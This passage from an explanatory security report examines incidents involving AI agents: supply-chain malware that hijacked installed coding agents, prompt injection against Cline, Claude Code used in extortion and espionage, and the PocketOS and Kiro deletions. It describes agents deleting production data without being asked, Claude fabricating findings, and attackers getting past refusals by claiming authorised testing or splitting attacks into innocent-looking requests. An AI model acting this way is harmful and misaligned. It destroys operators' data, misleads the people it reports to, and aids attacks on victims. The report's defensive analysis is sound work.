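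AWS first described an attempted change that had not affected any end users. Two days later, it revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed the malicious code, but that a syntax error had kept the code from running. Some users disagreed because they could see the code running.

Amazon's own entry in the public vulnerability database, copied in RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, resolves most of this disagreement. The injected code ran on customers' machines when the editor opened, but because of an error in the command that should have started the agent, the agent never received its instructions.

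The Stack quotes Corey Quinn, a well-known commentator on AWS, who doubted that the company could know this. The instructions told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the victim's own computer, where AWS couldn't look. But a malformed command should fail in the same way on every machine, and AWS could confirm that by testing the code itself. Quinn's objection would be strong if the attack had worked some of the time.

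Other misuse of the token is harder to rule out. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, asked AWS when the attacker had stolen it and which other projects the attacker could have changed with it. He pointed out that the attacker could have used the same access to put a backdoor into several of Amazon's developer tools.

The attacker told 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective and was meant to expose Amazon's "security theater". This may be true, but the typo could also have been accidental, and the code doesn't show which. Either way, the attacker had got past AWS's controls, and customers were safe because the attacker's code was defective. Nobody knows whether the agent would have followed the instructions if the command had worked.

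### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool that helps programmers build large software projects, with about six million installations a week. Programmers get it from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm. The attack is known as s1ngularity, after the name of the repositories it created.

*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for Nx, traces the attack to an automated check on pull request titles. The check inserted each title into a shell command, so any command in the title would run, the same kind of mistake that allows SQL injection. The check also ran with the project's permissions, even when an outsider opened the pull request. The attacker used it to start the publishing process with a malicious script, which stole the npm token Nx used to publish new versions.

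Nx had already removed the faulty check from the main version of its code. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, a copy of Nx's GitHub advisory, says that the attacker probably used an outdated branch that still contained the check.

The malicious versions of the main package began appearing at 6:32 p.m., and npm had removed them by 10:44 p.m. Two minor packages stayed up until the next morning. Some people received the malware without choosing to install anything because Nx's VS Code extension was installing the new versions automatically, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

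On a victim's machine, the malware ran as soon as npm installed the package:

1. Ordinary code collected the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, along with the settings that programs keep in memory, which often include passwords and keys.
2. The malware looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts off and asked for a list of files that might be valuable, such as cryptocurrency wallets or configuration files.
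3. Ordinary code read the files on the list.
4. The malware used the victim's own GitHub account to create a public repository and upload everything to it. Anyone could then copy the data, and the attacker didn't need a server that investigators could trace.

The agent only had to list the files. Two of the three versions of the request barred it from reading or changing them, except as needed to identify them. Such a request resembles ordinary work for a coding agent, and the agent could not see that another program would steal the files afterwards.

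GitHub took the public repositories down, but this did not disable the stolen tokens. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later. On 28 August attackers began a second wave, using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. This wave had done more damage than the first by the time GitHub had revoked most of the tokens, around 30 August. The next day, attackers used two more accounts to publish over 500 repositories from one organisation.

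GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, made its own count:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: victims | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 systems |
| First wave: leaked secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Second wave: secrets in those repositories | Thousands, still valid | 82,901 |

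The two companies counted different things, and GitHub was deleting the repositories they were working from. GitGuardian's 82,901 is not a count of working passwords, since old code contains many expired ones. The counts also exclude people who ran the malware but had no working GitHub program for it to upload through.

### How often the agents helped

Wiz examined data from more than a thousand victims and found that the agents failed at every stage:

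- **Installation:** About half the victims had at least one of the three agents. Most of those had Claude, while about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some agents couldn't run because of missing credentials or an account without credit. Claude sometimes stopped because the user had never accepted the mode that skips permission prompts.
- **Refusal:** Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
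- **Search:** Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read defeated almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the agents searched only the folder that held Nx and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

Overall, the attackers stole files through the agents in under a quarter of cases. They changed their request twice during the evening, apparently to improve this rate. In one version, they claimed the search was an authorised security test, which made the models refuse more often.

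The refusals are encouraging, but they don't show that refusal training can handle this kind of attack. Claude didn't refuse in three-quarters of its responses, and an attacker who had tested the request for a week could have found wording that worked better. The folder limits are a more dependable defence.

### Would an ordinary script have done as well?

Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the more than 20,000 files stolen with the agents' help. That is at most about 5% of the 2,000 or more secrets that leaked in the first wave. Wiz also saw no sign that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency data, although the first version of the request included wallets.

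The second wave used GitHub tokens, which ordinary code had collected from every victim whose data appeared online. The attackers would still have exposed thousands of private repositories without the agents. The agents contributed little to the total harm, though a few of the extra secrets they found may have been valuable, since most of those opened AI services or cloud accounts.

An ordinary script could probably have found more. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that the attackers in both incidents could have had a model write the code beforehand, tested it, and put it in the package. That code would have run the same way every time, with no risk of a model refusing. It would also have left no records with the AI companies, which could have cut the attackers off if the campaign had lasted longer.

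Attackers still have some reasons to use the victim's agent. Security software often looks for known patterns of malicious code, and a prompt written in English contains none. It may also allow commands from a coding agent that it would block from an unknown program. Researchers who run suspicious software in a test environment might see nothing happen unless they have installed an agent there. Wiz considered these possibilities but suspected that the attackers mostly wanted to try something new.

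An agent would be more useful to an attacker for work that requires judgement, such as deciding which of a company's 5,000 documents would embarrass it, than for finding files called "wallet". In August 2025, researchers found PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that used a model to examine the victim's files and write a personal ransom note. It ran its own model on the machine, so no AI company could monitor or block it. PromptLock turned out to be an academic project.

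The Amazon agent never started, and the Nx agents mostly searched for files, less effectively than an ordinary file search would have. Koi's argument about unpredictability is therefore better as a warning about later attacks than as an account of these two.

### Cline and the attacks of 2026

In a February 2026 attack on the coding agent Cline, one agent probably helped expose the publishing credentials, which the attacker then used to install another agent on users' machines.

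Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that Cline had set up Claude in December to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it, so an instruction injected in the report's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. The sorting job had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache (files saved to speed up later jobs) with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could put altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly build to use them, and steal the publishing credentials.

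The sorting job read untrusted text and could act on it, which is the combination Willison had objected to in Meta's Rule of Two. The job seemed acceptable because it had no secrets itself, but an attacker could reach them in one more step.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Its npm management page showed no active tokens, so the company thought the work was finished.

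Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Khan had found signs of tampering in the nightly builds, which suggests that the thief used the route he described, but Cline's account doesn't document the theft.

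Rizwan is right that OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the claim that it posed no security risk is too generous. The malware in the Nx attack started agents that were already installed, and an agent the user doesn't know about gives the next piece of malware another one to start. The immediate danger was small, since a newly installed agent can't do much without an account with a model provider, and missing accounts had already stopped some of the agents in the Nx attack.

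Most large supply-chain attacks still didn't need agents. In July 2026, AWS attributed the compromises of several popular npm packages to a single North Korean group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group*. AWS linked the compromises through tampered packages, install scripts, and reused code, all techniques that are older than coding agents.

Amazon Q also had a flaw that let a malicious project run commands as soon as a user opened it and agreed to trust it, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to steal cloud credentials.

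### Comparing the remedies

Nx and Cline no longer keep permanent npm tokens for publishing. Instead, GitHub's build system authenticates to npm for each release and receives temporary permission to publish. Each release also carries a signed record, called provenance, of the source code and build it came from. Nx requires a person to approve every release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

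These controls would have stopped someone with a stolen token from publishing the bad Nx and Cline releases. The malicious Nx packages had no provenance, which is how the team recognised them, but npm let people install them anyway. Provenance would not have protected Amazon Q users, because AWS's own system built that release from AWS's repository and the signed record would have been accurate. AWS needed someone to review every change before release, and a token that couldn't make changes.

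Short-lived credentials would have helped most after the Nx theft. If the victims' GitHub tokens had expired within an hour, few would have worked when the second wave began two days later. Short-lived credentials would also have made Cline's mistake harmless. The Amazon attacker claimed to have had access since late June, and an expiring token would at least have forced the attacker to steal another.

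Short-lived credentials help less against an attacker who moves quickly or controls the system that issues them. In one case after the Nx attack, attackers used a developer's stolen GitHub token to get into a company's AWS account. Google's report, quoted in Divergent's *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access*, says they took over the company's cloud within 72 hours. They abused the trusted connection between GitHub and AWS, which exists so that companies don't have to store permanent keys.

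The remaining remedy is to prevent other programs from starting an agent with approvals off. Claude requires the user to accept this mode first, which already stopped some of the Nx malware. An agent could also require a person to confirm each time, or refuse to run in this mode outside a disposable container. Either change would inconvenience people who run agents in automated jobs, though they could use a sandbox instead.

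This would have protected fewer than 100 secrets in the Nx attack, so it was the least urgent of the three in 2025. It is also the easiest to get around. Malware that runs with the user's permissions can often change the agent's settings, including any record that the user has accepted the risk. A company can prevent that by storing those settings where only an administrator can change them. But the malware could still steal the key that the agent uses to access its model, then use that key to run its own agent.

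## Claude Code used for extortion and espionage

The Nx attackers used agents that their victims had installed. In two other campaigns in 2025, the attackers used Claude Code themselves, and the model carried out much of the work. One attacker was a criminal extorting money, and the other, according to Anthropic, was a group working for the Chinese state. In 2026, agents under test broke into organisations that no user had asked them to attack.

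### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who stole victims' files and threatened to publish them. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt the files instead and charge for the key.

The campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) says the criminal "targeted" the 17, so it isn't clear that all of them lost data. Several did, including a defence contractor and a financial institution.

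The criminal ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. A file of standing instructions, which Claude Code kept in its prompt throughout, claimed that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. It also listed preferred methods and targets. Claude then helped at every stage:

1. It scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in to company networks from outside, looking for weak ones.
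2. During live break-ins, it identified the most important servers and collected passwords.
3. It wrote malware and disguised existing tools. When antivirus software caught the first attempts, it suggested new disguises.
4. It extracted thousands of personal records, including bank details and medical information, and sorted them by what they might earn.
5. It studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

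Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report says elsewhere that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. The ransom notes in the report are simulations by Anthropic's staff, so they aren't evidence for the case.

Anthropic has also described the criminal's role in two ways. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security news site OODA Loop. In November, when Anthropic reported a more autonomous case, it wrote that humans in the earlier one had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if Claude worked on every stage under the criminal's direction, but Klein's makes the model sound much more independent.

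Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but hasn't said what led to the discovery. After the bans, it began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method, and gave partners and authorities technical indicators, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help others recognise the same attacker.

### The espionage campaign

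In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a second campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be one target in six if a handful means about five.

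The group built software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. It connected Claude to a browser, remote machines and security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. People made the main decisions:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
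| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed possible weaknesses, at several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, then wrote and tested code to exploit it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Spreading through a network | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials and access to the most sensitive systems |
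| Taking data | Searched databases, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the data by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that someone else could resume it | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In a blog post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

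Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Lemkin had the same trouble with Replit's agent, which made up test results, but in this case the unreliability gave the victims some protection. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

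The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, while the blog post applies it to the whole campaign. The report's claim is narrower, because tactical work excludes choosing the targets and probably excludes building the software that ran the attacks. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

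Two examples in the full report allow a rough check:

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

Measured by time, Claude did at least 86% of the work, so Anthropic's estimate is plausible and may even be low. But time is a poor measure of contribution, because a machine can run for hours after a person spends a few minutes setting it up.

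Anthropic originally wrote in its blog post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack, but corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At two requests a second, 5,000 requests would take about 42 minutes. That rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it supports the claim that software was driving Claude. It is weak evidence of how good Claude's decisions were, since an ordinary network scanner is fast too.

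### The dispute over the evidence

Critics quickly noticed that the November report contained none of the technical indicators that security companies usually publish so that other organisations can search their own records for the same attacker. Without these indicators or any victim's name, outsiders couldn't confirm that the campaign had happened. Anthropic also didn't publish the evidence behind its "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state.

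In Anthropic's defence, the company could see only how the group used Claude, so it would have had fewer traces than a security firm that had examined a victim's network. It also shared information privately with victims, partners and authorities, who may have needed it more than the public. But Claude ran commands against real targets, so Anthropic's records should have contained at least some addresses and file names worth publishing.

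Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, includes indicators for several other groups and, according to the radio station WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts. One case also has some outside support, because Microsoft had already described the method that a Russian espionage group used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. These details make the new cases more credible but add no evidence about GTG-1002. The new report also calls the November campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which sounds less certain than before.

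The second objection is that Anthropic was judging its own product. Saying that Claude did the work of a team of hackers also advertises Claude, and the November report goes on to recommend AI for cyber defence. But the report also includes embarrassing details that Anthropic had little reason to invent. It says that spies got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security firm, used Claude to break into government agencies, and were sometimes hindered by results it had fabricated. Anthropic's claims deserve more doubt when they are flattering and hard to check, such as the 80 to 90% figure or the claim that this was the first attack of its kind.

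Critics also pointed out that the group mostly used familiar open-source tools, which hackers were automating long before Claude. Anthropic agrees about the tools but argues that this makes the case more worrying, because other groups can get them and copy the approach. A handful of successes in 30 attempts doesn't show how much Claude added. That would require knowing how many intrusions the same people could have managed without it, and how much time and money they would have needed.

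Later test results make it easier to believe that a model can carry out a long intrusion. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in a simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once it had gained access. However, Opus 5 is much newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used, so the result does not show that GTG-1002's model could do the same.

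The evidence makes it likely that both campaigns happened and that Claude did much of the hands-on work. The attribution to China and Claude's exact share of the work depend on Anthropic's own account.

### Why refusal is harder here

AgentHarm's tasks were openly malicious, so a model could recognise them from the request. Malicious hacking is harder to recognise because companies pay security professionals to use similar methods. In a penetration test, a tester tries to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester scans the network, tries passwords and writes code to exploit a flaw, often with the same tools a criminal would use.

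The client's permission separates the two, and that permission is in a contract the model can't check. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both claimed to be doing authorised security work. This claim doesn't always work, and agents refused more often when the Nx attackers tried it. But someone with their own account can keep rewording it until it works.

GTG-1002 made the decision harder still by splitting up the attack. Suppose one copy of Claude receives a list of passwords and a request to check which still work. A company might want this done after a leak. Nothing in the request shows that another copy stole the passwords an hour earlier, or that a third will use them to download a database. The attackers' software tracked the whole plan, so no single request had to reveal it.

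This explains only part of what happened. A penetration tester might copy a few records to prove that a break-in worked, but has no reason to write a ransom note. In the extortion campaign, Claude wrote the ransom notes, calculated the demands and drew up "profit plans" that included selling the data to other criminals. No contract could have made that legitimate, and a well-trained model should have refused to do it, regardless of what it had been told earlier.

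Refusing all such work would stop some attackers, but it would also stop defenders. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. In September 2025, the month it detected that campaign, Anthropic (2025) added a section to its usage policy listing the kinds of network attack it prohibits. The policy clarifies what users can be banned for, but it doesn't help Claude determine who has permission.

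### Testing malicious use of Claude Code

Anthropic tests Claude Code with malicious requests, such as writing malware or software that secretly monitors someone, and with legitimate but sensitive ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. It includes the legitimate requests because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Anthropic runs each request ten times.

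This test replaced an easier one as the more useful measure. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model refused all but one of 150 malicious requests in the older coding test, which the company called saturated. The newer test left more room for improvement:

| Model and conditions | Card | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
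| Sonnet 4.5, no extra instructions | February 2026 | 63.06% | 96.56% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with instructions | February 2026 | 95.10% | 98.20% |
| Opus 4.6, no extra instructions | February 2026 | 83.20% | 91.75% |
| Opus 4.6, with instructions | February 2026 | 99.59% | 95.59% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
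| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 89.00% | 99.82% |

The extra instructions were Claude Code's system prompt and a reminder, each time Claude read a file, to consider whether it was malicious. They improved both scores for all four models in the February card. This is encouraging because instructions that only made a model more cautious would have lowered the second score.

The July models also ran with Claude Code's system prompt. Their refusal rates were lower, but Anthropic had since expanded the malicious set from 49 requests to 61, so the drop doesn't show that Claude got worse. In the July card, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than any other model but also failed on about one legitimate request in 12.

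Anthropic tests computer use with 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. The system cards include no matching score for legitimate computer-use tasks, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 has better judgement or is just more reluctant overall. The newer Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often, so the trend may not last.

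An 89% refusal rate means Opus 5 went along with about 67 of 610 malicious attempts in Claude Code. As with the injection rates, the average doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain by trying again.

GTG-1002 might not have needed any of those 67 failures. Many of its tasks resembled the legitimate requests, which Opus 5 completes 99.82% of the time. A model could get a perfect score on both halves of the test and still carry out an attack split into innocent-looking requests. To measure that risk, Anthropic would need to send the model a whole campaign split up this way and see how much of it the model carried out.

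### What monitoring the account adds

The refusal rates don't account for some of the safeguards customers encounter. For Opus 5, a probe examines the model's internal activity in all traffic. If the probe detects a possible cyberattack, it passes the conversation to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier particularly on long agent tasks.

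These safeguards also block some legitimate security work, so professionals and companies can apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example to use Claude for penetration tests. The application is a better place to ask about permission than the chat, where users can lie without consequence. But knowing who a customer is doesn't prove that the owner of every target has agreed, and an exempt account would be valuable to steal.

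Account-level monitoring can also reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. One network scan means little, but scans of 30 unrelated organisations, followed by password tests and large downloads, look much more like a spying campaign than a series of penetration tests. But the pattern takes time to appear, and GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations before Anthropic cut off its access.

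Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Monitoring therefore catches real attackers, but the share it catches can't be determined from this total.

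Some attackers use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, instead of their own accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist rotated between the keys, so the attacks were mixed in with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. To catch attackers who use stolen keys, Anthropic has to notice unusual activity from an established customer, and disabling the key also cuts off that customer. Attackers can also avoid monitoring by running their own model, as PromptLock did.

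Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from state services to individuals. Two Chinese undergraduates took part in one operation that targeted about 50 organisations. The company selected its most notable cases for the September report, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

Anthropic also found no cyberattacks that used its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and pointed to the additional safeguards on Mythos. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have reported no attacks if its monitoring had missed them.

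## The PocketOS deletion and the dispute over responsibility

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, nine months after Replit's agent had deleted Lemkin's. Replit had supplied both the agent and the database in the earlier case. At PocketOS, Anthropic supplied the model, the code editor Cursor was the harness, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database, so more companies could be held responsible.

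The fullest account comes from the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He describes these steps:

1. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
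3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out immediately.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

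### What the agent was doing and what Railway recovered

Press accounts differ on the agent's task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent "against live infrastructure", while Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* says the original problem was in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, though Railway probably couldn't see Crane's prompt. The evidence therefore best supports a staging task. TechSpot is still partly right, because the token gave the agent access to production whether or not Crane knew it.

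Neither Crane nor Railway explains why an attempted fix in staging deleted the production volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared a volume. Its explanation, like that of Replit's agent, is weak evidence. The environments may have shared a volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one.

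Many reports also end with PocketOS running on its old backup. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes significant gaps in the data. That was true when Crane wrote his post, but on 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the same but qualifies it with "apparently". Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* reports that 46 minutes of data were permanently lost, but that figure appears in neither Crane's post nor Railway's. The main harm was therefore a weekend of disruption, and little or no data was permanently lost.

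According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite copies of all customers' data in case of disasters such as hardware failure. He also says the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

### Five conditions

| Condition | Would PocketOS have lost its data without it? | Who could have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed what the deletion would affect | Probably not, if it had checked and understood the answer | Anthropic, though only by making such guesses rarer |
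| The agent could read a file containing the token | No, unless it found another token | PocketOS |
| The token could delete production storage | No | Railway and PocketOS |
| Railway deleted the volume without confirmation | No, if a person had to confirm | Railway |
| The backups were on the same volume | Only briefly, since PocketOS could have restored a recent copy | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping its own copy elsewhere |

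Crane wrongly complains that every Railway token has unlimited access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's was the broadest kind. But a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Domains normally belong to the live app, so a token for managing them would presumably need access to production. Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that can change domains but can't delete storage. The only finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that a user signs in to through Railway.

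Whether a confirmation would have helped also depends on its design. Having to type the volume's name on a website gives a person a moment to notice a mistake, but an agent using an API could just fill in the name. Crane recognises this and asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message or email. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, but those commands were mixed in with routine requests. Someone who hasn't asked to delete anything is much less likely to approve an email about deleting the production database without thinking.

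Railway chose a delay instead. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway now applies the same delay to deletions requested by software, and it delays deleting the backups as well. The delay doesn't interrupt automated jobs that routinely delete volumes, and it would have been enough for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help a customer who noticed the loss after three days, or one whose agent emptied the database but left the volume in place.

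### Four parties to blame

PocketOS would have avoided most of the damage if almost any one of these conditions had been absent, so each party can truthfully point to one that another party controlled.

Opus 4.6 deleted a volume without being asked, using a credential intended for something else. Even if it had been right that the deletion would affect only PocketOS's staging data, it didn't have permission to destroy that data. Crane says he was using the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. His claim that the agent broke every rule goes too far, because one of the rules it quoted bans destructive commands in git, the system that stores the history of a project's code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command. The rule's purpose was clear enough, though. Anthropic could reply that every model makes some mistakes and that users should plan for them, which is a good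 reason to have other safeguards but doesn't authorise the deletion.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions which might destroy a production environment. A customer who reads that can reasonably expect Cursor to stop an agent from deleting a production database. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" but the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, Cursor's read-only mode.

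But Crane doesn't say in his post which mode he was using, or whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. Clauday claims that Crane used only Plan Mode, but the post doesn't support this. If the claim is true, Cursor's failure would be severe, because a read-only mode had allowed a deletion. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Without the session's settings and logs, it is hard to tell whether a guardrail failed or was never on.

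**The cloud provider.** Railway let people undo deletions made in its dashboard, but not deletions made by software. Abdelwahab admits that Railway had also made its most powerful token the easiest to create. Crane says that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway was promoting a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but this contradicted Railway's own documentation. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee cited the documentation and replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent. Nothing in the customer's message suggests that an agent was involved. The incident also weakens Abdelwahab's argument that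 a human, unlike an agent, knows the difference between production and staging, since people confuse them too and the dashboard had an undo button for that reason.

In its defence, Railway says the request carried a valid token and that customers' automated systems depend on Railway obeying such requests. This justifies accepting the request, but not destroying the data immediately.

Much of the public blamed Crane, the customer. That reaction gave Baba Aissa (2026) its headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Crane's company created a token without finding out what it could do, left it where an agent could read it, and kept no recent backup outside Railway. The documentation warned about the immediate deletion and the backups. The rental businesses were also paying PocketOS, not Railway or Cursor, to look after their bookings.

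Crane answers that nothing warned him what the token could do when he created it, and Abdelwahab accepts that the process didn't make the choice obvious. That is a fair defence for the token, but it doesn't excuse the three-month-old backup, because a company needs a recent copy of its customers' data whether or not it uses agents.

The model is mostly to blame for attempting the deletion, though Cursor may share that blame. Railway and PocketOS are mostly to blame for how much damage it did. Railway had the best opportunity to prevent that damage, because one change to its interface protects every customer and it had already built the undo feature. PocketOS could protect only itself, but it had more reason than anyone to do so. The rental businesses had no say in any of these choices.

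Railway's repairs address some of this. The delay is in place, but Abdelwahab promises only to review how customers choose tokens. He also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". A fixed set of tools rules out some actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database.

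### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon has firmly defended the view that such incidents are the user's fault. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, went down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro had been working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

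Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. But it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected because of a human error, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, that only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected, and that no customers had asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

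The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its rebuttal, Amazon disputes the cause and the scale but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have tried a smaller repair first, and an ordinary script would have done only what its author wrote.

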